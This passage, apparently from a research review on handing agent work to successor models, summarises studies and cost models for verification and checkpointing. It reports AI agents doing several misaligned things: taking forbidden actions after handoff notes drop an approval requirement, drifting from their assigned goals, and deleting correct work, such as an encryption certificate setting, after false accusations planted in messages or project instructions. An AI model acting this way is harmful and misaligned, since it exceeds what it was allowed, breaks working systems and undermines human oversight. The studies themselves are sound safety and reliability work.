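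A complete description of a blocker includes an instruction to stop, the condition that must be met, who can meet it, and what the agent may safely do in the meantime. Sun and colleagues call a blocker "preserved" if the handoff still makes the action depend on resolving it. They call it "deactivated" if the handoff no longer does so and omits the blocker, presents it as a caveat, postpones it, or leaves out details needed to act on it. A deactivated blocker may therefore still appear in the notes.

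| How the handoff treated the blocker | Episodes | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed it on unchanged | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Summarized it repeatedly | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarized it but kept a fixed structure | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left it for the next agent to resolve | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeatedly called the action low risk | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
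| Cited a similar past case or exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Four other kinds of handoff deactivated between 34% and 50% of blockers. Citing a past case combines a weakened requirement with an outdated one. In one example, an expired exception that had covered something else became a reason to go ahead.

Repeated summaries damaged the most blockers, but leaving the blocker for the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. This may be because a summary mostly loses information, and the next agent can still choose cautiously without it, while a note that leaves approval to the next agent can look like permission to decide. The number of damaged notes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they will cause.

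These percentages measure what happens after a given kind of handoff, not how often blockers disappear in practice, because Sun and colleagues chose how each handoff would treat the blocker. The tasks are also synthetic office scenarios with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. For the repeated summaries, a single model wrote the whole sequence in one reply, rather than several agents passing the work along. Sun and colleagues also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let a mere caveat stop it, which probably increased the number of forbidden actions.

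Results also varied widely by model. Across all handoff types, DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning deactivated 70.4% of blockers and took forbidden actions in 43.1% of episodes. GPT-5.4 mini deactivated 22.7% and never took a forbidden action. In a smaller test on other models, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning deactivated only 2.9%.

Summaries from automatic compaction can cause similar losses in the middle of an agent's own work. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes between a summary deleting a rule and a model giving too little weight to a rule that is still in a long context. A successor with the full transcript avoids the deletion but may still give the rule too little weight.

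Studies of compaction on longer tasks mostly measure whether the agent finishes, not whether it still follows the rules. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took runs that had succeeded, replaced the context with a summary partway through, and had models continue from there. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 5, completed 68.5% of the tasks, and the average was 56.7%. The summary may not have caused all of those failures, because a model that succeeds once can fail on a second attempt. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods on three sets of long tasks and found that none consistently beat the default, in which the agent summarizes its own work. Saving the full conversation to a file beforehand didn't consistently help either.

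### Repairing the notes or checking before acting

Sun and colleagues then tested whether better notes would prevent the forbidden actions. They used 64 handoffs, about 95% of which had a deactivated blocker, and ran each one twice per condition. With the original notes, the executor recognized the blocker in 6.2% of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. When the researchers restored all four parts of the description, the executor recognized the blocker in 99.2% of runs and never took a forbidden action.

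The instruction to stop mattered most. Forbidden actions rose to 7.0% when everything except that instruction was restored, but stayed at zero when any one of the other parts was left out instead. In a separate test with newly written notes, adding only the instruction to stop cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. A note that reads "Approval is missing" is therefore much weaker than one that reads "Do not send this until security approves it."

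They also left the notes unchanged and told the executor to check for authorization before acting, which cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. Stricter versions of the instruction cut them to zero. But the notes were still damaged, so another agent that received them without the instruction could make the mistake the first one avoided. A team that judges its handoffs only by whether the next agent behaved safely would not notice the damage.

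A successor that finds a weakened requirement should therefore follow the original requirement and correct the notes. If it inherits "live database still needs sign-off" in the notes for the order service, it can look up what the user said and write: "Do not run the conversion on the live database. The database owner has to approve it first and hasn't. Until then, work only on staging."

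## Whether successors catch inherited errors or adopt them

Errors in a handoff would matter less if successors usually noticed them, but there are reasons to expect both that they will and that they won't.

A language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next in its context, so it tends to continue careful work carefully, and more mistakes are a natural continuation of a string of mistakes. In the order service, a successor might read 40 turns in which its predecessor wrongly assumed that the delivery company's software accepts `shipping_address`. The most natural next turn would repeat that assumption.

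But a newcomer has no stake in the earlier choices. Someone who has spent a day on a plan tends to defend it, while a colleague may see the flaw in minutes. If models favor their own output, as the research above suggests, a different model should judge the work more harshly.

How much of a newcomer the successor is also depends on how it receives the history. Some harnesses let the new model continue the old conversation, as Ganz and colleagues did in their multi-message test. The predecessor's turns then appear where the successor's own would, perhaps with no sign that another model wrote them. A successor that gets only the files or a note is more clearly an outsider.

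### How old errors cause new ones

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors in a model's history affect its later work. They gave each model a dictionary in which five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning, and all but the two smallest of seven open models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

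The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and scored its answer at turn 100. They marked the answer correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors did not lower the score by themselves. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the new addition wrong. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

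Larger models handled long histories better but were no less vulnerable to errors in them. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, where smaller ones had become less accurate. But the large models' accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers added errors to the history.

Small losses of accuracy matter over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never corrects itself, then the number of steps it can complete without error with probability *s* is about:

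*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

A model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, but only 34 steps at 98%. If errors in the inherited history lowered a successor's accuracy from 99% to 98%, they would roughly halve the number of steps it could expect to finish.

Sinha and colleagues told models to re-check their previous total on every turn and recalculate it if necessary, with mixed results. The checks helped Gemma 3 models at first, but they filled the context window and accuracy later collapsed. Qwen3 models that reason before answering gained almost nothing, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

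Those reasoning models hardly needed the help, though, since their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right rather than for continuing the text. Sinha and colleagues also found that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to write out their steps didn't have the same effect. Removing most of the history helped them, but a running total is an unusually easy case because the model needs so little of it.

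A simpler kind of inherited error is a wrong value that the successor copies forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a long list of records and number each one. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's history, about 100 steps in. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When he also put the correct number before every later message, all 20 runs recovered, usually within one step.

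A single correction was less reliable. In another test, irrelevant text before each message made the model lose count, and Serval corrected it once, after its first error. In 5 of the 15 runs where he did this, the count never became right again, and in at least four others it recovered and then went wrong again. A developer who corrects a false note by adding a remark further down may get the same result, although Serval's task told the model to continue the previous count. Replacing the false note is probably safer, but Serval didn't test that.

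Both experiments use artificial tasks. They also put the errors into the model's own turns, so they most closely resemble cases where a successor continues the old conversation. To see whether something similar happens in ordinary agent work, Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that agents had compounded their own earlier mistakes in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household tasks. They warn that such judgments are subjective.

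### Continuing a run that has lost its goal

A successor can also inherit a mistaken idea of what the task is for. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulated hedge fund, where an agent chose stocks each quarter and its instructions told it to maximize profit and ignore carbon emissions. Messages from stakeholders kept urging it to consider the environment. The researchers measured how far the agent had drifted from its instructions by how it had invested the money:

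drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) ÷ total budget

A score of 0 means that all the money fits the goal, and 1 means that none of it does.

GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted from its goal in response to the messages, while the newer models' drift stayed at almost zero for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then took one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 more steps. The instructions and the pressure were unchanged, but several models that had kept to the goal on their own now abandoned it.

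In a second version, the agent first had to cut emissions and then, once the fund reached a target, switch to maximizing profit. GPT-4o-mini handled the first phase, which lasted 16 or 32 steps, and the first 10 steps of the second. A newer model then took over. The researchers ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The table shows which models consistently returned to the assigned goal after taking over.

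| Successor | Trading, after pressure | Trading, after 16-step phase | Trading, after 32-step phase | Emergency room, after pressure | Emergency room, after goal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
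| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No | No |

Only GPT-5.1 recovered every time. Reasoning helped in the trading tests, but less than in the running-total task, where it had given complete protection. When Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over without reasoning after the pressured run, they generally increased the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it.

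The transcripts show how a model can identify the goal correctly and still fail to meet it. After the 32-step phase, most successors put each new quarter's money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Qwen3-235B made the same mistake in a run without a handoff, with stocks it had bought itself. It called two of them severe underperformers and "prime candidates for sale," then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders." A successor on a programming task could easily do the same, writing new code that follows the request while leaving the inherited mistake in place. In *SWE-Residual*, none of the models discarded the inherited changes either.

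Clearer instructions solved this for GPT-5-mini. In the results above, the instructions told the agent to apply the goal to existing investments as well as new money. After the pressured run, GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to the goal with that line but struggled to do so without it. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all. Adding the line takes almost no effort, so a developer may as well tell a successor that the request covers the work already in the files.

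Menon and colleagues also tested whether models stick with their own past choices. They had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with reasoning usually noticed the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped its own old goal easily but adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift, the opposite of what we would expect from the newcomer argument. But the two tests differ in other ways, and nobody ran the fairer comparison of giving models identical histories labeled as their own or another model's.

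The trading results after pressure all come from continuing one GPT-4o-mini run, with 10 repetitions per model, and they varied a lot between repetitions. Recovery was much better in the emergency room setting, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The goals may matter too, since "drift" there meant treating the sickest patients first, which many people would consider an improvement. Menon and colleagues finished their experiments in February 2026, so the results are weak evidence about models released since.

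### Starting from a failed attempt

*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from the agent company Letta, describes a test with real files and commands. Letta had GPT-4o-mini attempt Terminal-Bench tasks and kept only the failed runs. Five stronger models then started from what those runs had left behind. They solved an average of 11.2% of the tasks, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark.

Some of that drop may not come from inheritance, because tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed are probably harder than average, and Letta doesn't say whether the two averages cover the same tasks. The comparison between kinds of handoff is more informative. Models did worse than on the original benchmark when they inherited only the files and machine state, worse again when they also had a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full list of actions. This agrees with what Ganz and colleagues found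 when strong models took over from weak ones.

KC and Budathoki, by contrast, found that the full log helped successors repair damage. But they had warned the successors about possible errors, and the logs stopped soon after the first edits, whereas Letta's successors read a failed run from start to finish. A short log that ends near the damage can help a successor locate it, while a long one may mostly contain reasons to continue in the wrong direction.

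The ranking of models also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on the original tasks, with 34.8%, but third when starting from failed runs. GPT-5 scored 20.2% on the original tasks but came first when starting from failed runs, though its own score didn't necessarily improve. A team choosing a successor should therefore test candidates on failed runs, because the ranking from clean starts can be different.

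Part of the difficulty may be that agents don't try to go back. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen could return to an earlier state. Even the strongest, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had limited success, and their stated reasoning suggested that they rarely tried to unless prompted. Explicit recovery instructions helped these general-purpose models much more than they helped open models trained specifically for computer use, though no model recovered completely even with them. The specialized models may have become too inclined to keep going, because their extra training consisted of runs that went straight to completion.

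### When the inherited history helps

All these tests deliberately gave the successor a bad start. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) instead paired nine models in every combination, whatever their quality. One model handled a conversation up to the last turn, and another gave the final answer. The researchers compared that answer with the one the second model gave when it handled the whole conversation itself.

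The study used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions about a passage, and later questions depend on earlier ones. In Multi-IF, a user adds instructions over three turns, such as a length limit or a required word, and the final answer has to satisfy all of them.

Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 changed the result by a statistically significant amount on CoQA and 18 did on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce three or four on each. Nine of the 16 changes on CoQA and 16 of the 18 on Multi-IF were improvements. GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, met all the instructions 13 percentage points more often when it took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when it worked alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 7.6 points worse when it took over from GPT-5-nano.

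The tendency to continue a pattern can be useful. A weak successor that copies a strong predecessor's habits may do better than it could alone, which fits the *AgentBaton* results described earlier. The tendency becomes a problem when the predecessor is the weaker model.

The CoQA results also show that a successor may fail to use evidence it has in view. The passage stayed in the conversation throughout, so the second model could always have checked the earlier answers, but Khraishi and colleagues conclude that it sometimes stayed consistent with them instead. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 4.5 points out of 100 when it took over from GPT-5-nano. A successor in the order service might similarly read "migration done" and never run the query that would disprove it, even with full access to the database.

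Khraishi and colleagues tested whether the individual models predict these effects. They split each change into an average effect of the first model, an average effect of the second, and a remainder specific to the pair. The two averages accounted for about 70% of the variation on each benchmark. But how well a model coped with another's history on CoQA was only weakly correlated (about 0.2) with how well it coped on Multi-IF, so a good successor for one kind of work may be a poor one for another. Khraishi and colleagues suggest replaying old conversations through a new model before switching to it, and a team could do the same with old handoffs.

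The changes were mostly small, and no model used tools or took more than one turn after the switch. In a long takeover, a successor has more chances both to notice an error and to build on it.

### Damaging work that was right

If a developer responds to these results by telling successors to distrust whatever they inherit, a successor may undo correct work that it had no good reason to doubt.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied this with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks in which someone or something falsely blames an agent's correct work for a problem. In some tasks, the agent resumed earlier work that came with saved evidence supporting it. In others, the agent built and checked the work itself before the accusation. The workspace always held the reasons for the work and its history, but the fact that would disprove the accusation was somewhere the agent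 couldn't look, such as a supplier's private dashboard. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed an approved certificate setting for a fault on a website. The site needed the certificate for encrypted connections and had no replacement. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged this but deleted the setting anyway, which left the service without encryption. Three other models with the same information kept the setting and asked the provider to check.

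To measure the damage, Mao and colleagues ran a fixed set of later events, such as customers connecting to the site, against whatever state the agent left. They counted a run as damaging if any of the events failed. A separate model judged whether the agent had accepted the blame, fully or in part, and agreed with experts in 85% of the runs they checked. These are the results for 14 models running in Claude Code:

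| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8.7% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.9% | 21.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Hy3 | 17.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 44.3% | 52.2% |
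| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

The weaker models mostly accepted the blame and acted on it. The stronger ones more often damaged work they had just defended. Claude Opus 5 cited the evidence in favor of the work and then damaged it anyway in 11.5% of all its runs, which made up more than half of its damaging runs. A successor that says the inherited work looks correct may therefore still change it.

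Grok 4.5's results also varied with the harness. It damaged correct work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode, another program for running coding agents, although it used the evidence about equally well in both.

For handoffs, the most useful result is that the harm depended on where the accusation appeared. It could come in a colleague's message, a planted document, a misleading error log, or the agent's own notes, which had drifted into doubts about work it had done correctly. Accusations were most dangerous in the project's standing instructions, a file that agents read as background to everything they do. Agents accepted those accusations and damaged the work in 39.7% of runs. The agent's own doubtful notes did much less harm. A predecessor that suspects a problem should therefore record it as an open question in its handoff notes rather than add it to the project instructions,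 where a successor is likely to treat it as policy.

These tests also offer some evidence on whether a newcomer is more willing to give up earlier work. On average, agents damaged inherited work about as severely as work they had just built themselves, though the four weakest models did considerably more damage to inherited work. Agents made better use of the evidence when the work was inherited, perhaps because someone had saved the evidence in a file for them. The comparison is rough because the inherited and self-built work involved different tasks.

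### Requiring evidence in both directions

A general instruction to be careful doesn't seem to keep a successor from making either mistake. Prompts to self-check did little to counter planted errors in the running-total task, and telling Opus that another model had written the transcript barely improved its results, while in CAVE-Bench the agents' doubts caused the damage.

Requiring new evidence worked much better. Mao and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 not to delete or reverse verified work unless they had new evidence in the workspace that they could check independently. Across four harnesses, the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. It fell to 11.9% when the harness blocked such changes until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed them, and to 10.8% when the harness blocked changes only after the agent had shown signs of giving in.

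Every accusation in CAVE-Bench was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues have not yet tested true accusations. In a real takeover, a rule that protects correct work could also protect mistakes, particularly if the predecessor had marked them as verified. The rule is safe only if "verified" means someone has evidence and the successor holds the predecessor's claims of success to the same standard.

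Suppose the successor reads in the order service's project instructions that the new field name has broken the delivery company's labels. The successor can't see the delivery company's system, and the instructions include no example of a broken label. It should ask for a failed label or an error message before deciding whether to change the six files back.

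## What to check when not everything can be checked

A successor that demands evidence for every inherited claim could spend longer checking the work than its predecessor spent doing it. Some checks save many times the effort they take and others aren't worth the effort, so a short calculation helps the successor decide which to do.

### When a check repays its cost

Suppose a piece of inherited work has a serious defect with probability *p*. If the defect surfaces late, after other work depends on it, it costs *L*. A successor that trusts the work therefore pays, on average:

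trusting = *pL*

Checking the work costs *v*. If there is a defect, the check detects it with probability *d*, and the successor repairs it early at a cost of *R*. Otherwise the check misses it and the successor still pays *L*. If the work is sound, the check may raise a false alarm with probability *f*, which costs *A* in wasted investigation or mistaken repairs. The average cost is:

checking = *v* + *p*[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*] + (1 − *p*)*fA*

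Suppose the work has a 30% chance of containing a defect. A defect found late loses 20 units of effort, a check takes 2, and an early repair or a false alarm takes 4. The check detects 70% of defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound work. The expected loss from trusting the work is then 0.3 × 20 = 6.00 units. The expected loss from checking it is 2 + 0.3 × (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 20) + 0.7 × 0.05 × 4 = 4.78 units, so checking is the better choice.

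The numbers are invented, but rearranging the formulas shows what matters in general. Checking pays when:

*pd*(*L* − *R*) > *v* + (1 − *p*)*fA*

The left side is the average effort saved by catching a defect early, and the right side is the total effort spent on the check and on false alarms. With the other numbers unchanged, checking is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.19. At *p* = 0.3, it is worthwhile if *d* is above about 0.45 or *L* is above about 14. If a defect takes no more effort to fix late than early, no check is worthwhile.

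In the real work reports described earlier, about one claim in five was unfaithful. If every unfaithful claim were a serious defect, checking an average claim would almost exactly break even in this example. Many are less serious, so checking every claim would probably lose money here, and so would checking none if a few claims carry most of the risk.

The detection rate, *d*, depends on both the check and the defect. In the order service, rerunning the tests might catch most bugs in the six edited files but can't reveal an unconverted staging row. For that defect, *d* is 0, and rerunning the tests raises the average cost from 6.00 to 8.14.

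Rereading the work and declaring it sound isn't much of a check either. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts an agent as verifying its work only if it obtains outside evidence, for instance by running the program on a concrete input, querying the service or inspecting the finished file, rather than just stating that the work "looks correct".

Detection can also get worse without warning. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a check that runs software and catches fewer errors once a tool silently degrades. A successor that keeps using the old value of *d* will then trust passing results too much. The model also separates inherited errors from new ones. Even a perfect check of the inherited work won't catch errors the successor makes later.

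### Whether to check twice

A passed check lowers the chance of a defect but rarely removes it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive how much confidence repeated checks add. In the notation used here, the odds of a defect after *t* passed checks are:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *f*)]^*t*

In the example, one pass of the check lowers the chance of a defect from 30% to about 12%, and a second lowers it to about 4%. The second pass isn't worth doing, because 12% is already below the break-even point of 19%.

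The formula also holds only if the checks miss defects independently. If the second check misses the same defects as the first, the chance stays at 12%. A successor with effort to spare should therefore try a different kind of check, such as counting the rows after running the tests.

### When checking does harm

A false alarm costs little if the successor investigates and finds nothing. It costs much more if the successor "repairs" work that was right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) treats the damage separately. If a check catches a share *c* of errors, the agent fixes a share *r* of those, and a false alarm leads it to break sound work with probability *b*, checking makes a step more reliable only when:

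*pcr* > (1 − *p*)*fb*

An agent that gets each step wrong 5% of the time completes ten steps without error about 60% of the time. Suppose a check catches 70% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and the agent fixes 90% of the errors caught but breaks 20% of the sound steps flagged. The ten-step success rate then rises to about 75%. If the agent gets only 1% of steps wrong, the same check makes it less reliable, because there are far fewer errors to catch but false alarms do about as much damage.

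Experiments on single answers show a similar effect. On a set of maths problems in *Think Again or Think Longer?*, checking every answer gave 75.5% accuracy and turned 2.2% of answers from right to wrong. Checking only selected answers gave 76.3% accuracy, reduced those changes to 1.0%, and used 26.8% fewer tokens after the first attempt. On a test of common-sense questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy.

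However, when the model had more room to reason on its first attempt, it reached 76.0% on the maths problems with 28% fewer tokens in total than selective checking used. A successor can't give its predecessor more room to reason, so it can use this approach only in its own work.

In *Anytime Verified Agents*, Patel (2026) also found that a system that checked selectively used fewer resources than one that always checked, at the same reliability. These tests cover maths, question answering and short programs, where a wrong answer doesn't spoil later work. In a takeover, *L* is often higher, so more checks should be worthwhile.

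### Restarting as a third option

A restart costs *W*, the effort of redoing the inherited work. The new work can also have a serious defect, with probability *q*, so on average:

restarting = *W* + *qL*

If a stronger model takes over and *q* is only 0.05, the expected total for restarting is *W* + 1.00 units. That is lower than the 4.78 for checking when the inherited work would take less than 3.78 units to redo. If the same model starts again and is as likely to fail as before, *q* is 0.3 and the total is *W* + 6.00, which is worse than trusting the old work. This fits the measured results described earlier, in which restarting helped strong models that took over from weak ones but rarely helped a model that replaced its own attempt.

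A successor can also check first and restart only if the check fails. The loss from restarting then replaces *R*. With *W* at 6 and *q* at 0.1, the loss is 5.62 for checking first, 6.00 for trusting and 8.00 for restarting immediately. The check is useful here because 70% of the time there is nothing to redo.

### How often to check during a long takeover

The calculation so far covers one decision, but a successor that works for hours also has to decide how often to stop and check. Engineers who run programs on supercomputers have studied a very similar problem for decades. Their programs run for days across thousands of processors, so the engineers periodically save a checkpoint from which the program can resume after a fault.

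Unlike a crash, a corrupted number may be hard to notice. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) study these silent errors in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. A program that saves its state without checking it may save the corruption too, and resume from a bad copy. Their remedy is to check the state immediately before saving. If the check passes, the program saves a state known to be correct. If it fails, the program returns to the last correct state and repeats the work since then. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, use the same design to extend the standard formula for crashes to silent errors.

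Let the program work for a time *T* between checkpoints. Each check costs *V*, each save costs *C*, and silent errors occur at an average rate *λ*. Two kinds of overhead then compete:

- Checking and saving add (*V* + *C*) ÷ *T* for each unit of work.
- An error occurs in a stretch of work with probability of about *λT*. The program notices only at the end, so it has to repeat the whole stretch, which takes *T*. Per unit of work, this adds *λT*.

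The total overhead is therefore about:

overhead = (*V* + *C*) ÷ *T* + *λT*

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −(*V* + *C*) ÷ *T*² + *λ* = 0, so the best interval is:

*T* = √((*V* + *C*) ÷ *λ*)

For crashes, the interval is √(2*C* ÷ *λ*). The extra factor of 2 is there because a crash stops the program at once, on average halfway through the interval, so only half the interval's work is lost. A silent error wastes the rest of the interval as well.

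Suppose an agent makes a serious silent error once every 400 minutes on average, a check takes 3 minutes and a save takes 1 minute. The best interval between checks is √(4 × 400) = 40 minutes. Checking and saving then add 10% to the work, and redoing work after errors adds another 10%. If the agent checked every 20 minutes or every 80, the total would rise only from 20% to 25%. An estimate of the error rate that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two, so it adds only about 5 percentage points.

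Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this rule with GPT-6 Astra. The model performed chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers and made an error in about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains were correct. A check took 0.874 times as much work as a step, so the approximate formula gives √(0.874 ÷ 0.049), or about four steps between checks. On 100 new chains, checking every four steps took the least work of the tested policies that met the reliability target. Only one chain failed, and the average chain took as much work as 25.2 steps, exactly as forecast.

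In that test, a program checked the work by calculating the right answer for a whole segment, which is seldom possible in real work. Zhao and colleagues also found that the model's error rate varied sharply between points in the chains, although the formula assumes it is constant.

### Where agents break the assumptions

According to *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, the original formula for how often to save checkpoints in case of a crash was designed for programs that can stop at any moment. An agent halfway through renaming a field can save its files, but the tests will fail whether or not it has made a mistake. It has to wait until the code can run to check its work, even if the best interval has passed.

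The formula also assumes that a check takes the same time however much work it covers. That is roughly true of a test suite, but a model that reviews a change by reading it takes longer when the change is bigger, so waiting to check more work at once saves no time. Zhao and colleagues show that if the time a check takes is proportional to the number of steps it covers, the best policy is to check after every step.

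Repeating the work may not help either. An agent that misread the delivery company's documentation will probably misread it again, whereas a calculation that went wrong because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the processor will nearly always come out right when rerun. After a failed check, the agent needs to change something, such as the instructions, the evidence or the model, before repeating the work.

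The most important difference is that an agent's checks miss defects. Aupy and colleagues can guarantee that the last checkpoint is correct only because their check is perfect. *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2017) combines checks that find only some errors with fully accurate ones. A successor can similarly run a few quick tests often and a thorough check before it relies on the result.

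If some errors escape detection at first, keeping several old checkpoints is safer, but how far back they go matters more than how many there are. Aupy and colleagues calculated the risk for a ten-day program that keeps its last three checkpoints, doesn't check for errors before saving, and detects them after a random delay. When each save takes 10 minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the chance that an error corrupts all three checkpoints before it is detected is about 1 in 2,600. When each save takes only 1 minute, the program saves at least every 35 minutes, and the risk rises to 1 in 2 because the three checkpoints cover too little time to protect against errors that are detected late.

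An agent can usually save its work in about a second with a version-control commit, so it can keep every commit instead of only the last three, and need not run a full check before each one. If a later check fails, the agent can find the last good version by binary search, as Aupy and colleagues suggest for checkpoints. It tests the middle commit, discards the half that can't contain the first bad one, and repeats. Finding the first bad commit among 32 takes about five checks, provided the defect stayed in the code once it appeared.

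A successor also rarely starts from a verified checkpoint. If its predecessor worked for four hours without a check and made silent errors at the rate in the example, the chance of at least one error is 1 − e^(−240/400), or about 45%. The first check after a handoff is therefore often the most valuable.

### Constraints that agents don't recheck

A successor can use the formulas to decide how much to check, but it still has to choose what to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how well agents make that choice. In the main scenario, an agent inherited six one-line memories about a company's attempts to grow. Each memory was linked to its source record, and the agent could look up only two of these records before choosing among five actions.

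One memory recorded that a targeted discount had lost customers and must not be used again. The ban had been withdrawn in a newer record, but the memory hadn't changed. A single lookup would have shown the agent both the old and new records. After the agent picked its two lookups, a competitor cut its prices again, which made the discount tempting. The agent then read the records it had asked for and decided. Nakayashiki counted a decision as correct if it followed the current record.

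Six Claude and GPT-5.6 models looked up the prohibition in 20.1% of episodes in the first run and 23.1% in a second run with new wording. When Nakayashiki replaced the loss and the prohibition with neutral statements, the rates rose to 66.9% and 72.9%. The agents checked the discount's record less often when it ruled something out. Nakayashiki's earlier work found that agents tend to check the memories that support a plan they already have.

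After the prohibition was out of date, agents still followed it in 77.3% and 74.7% of episodes in the first two runs, and in 74.7% in a separate scenario about choosing a supplier. In the first two runs, all 69 agents that looked it up and saw the new record acted in line with that record, compared with 3 of the 231 that didn't see it.

Nakayashiki then overrode one of the agent's two lookups so that it always returned the record on the prohibition. The agent still saw only two records.

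| Test | Correct with the agent's own choice | Correct with one lookup redirected |
|---|---|---|
| First run | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier | 38 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| Choosing a supplier, corrected text | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| First scenario, conditions interleaved | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

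The original supplier scenario contained contradictory deadlines, and Nakayashiki reports it alongside the corrected version. In the interleaved test, he also supplied an unrelated record in the same way. This raised the share of correct decisions by only 7.3 percentage points, within the range of chance, compared with 80.7 points for the relevant record. When the prohibition was still in force, the redirected lookup hardly changed what the agents did.

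The redirected lookup relied on the experimenter knowing which memory was out of date, which a successor would not know. So Nakayashiki tested rules that an agent could follow without that knowledge, using six memories, three of which stated constraints. He added a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that state a limit on one of the actions the agent is considering, which raised correct decisions from 16 of 150 to 150 of 150. A rule to prefer the oldest memories made no difference.

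Part of this success comes from the small number of constraints. With two lookups and three constraints, an agent that followed the rule and picked at random would find the outdated one two-thirds of the time. With one lookup, the rule raised the share that found it from 0.3% to 43.7%, not far above the 33% expected from random choice. The outdated constraint also happened to block the most tempting action. If a different constraint is outdated, the rule may lead the agent to check the wrong one.

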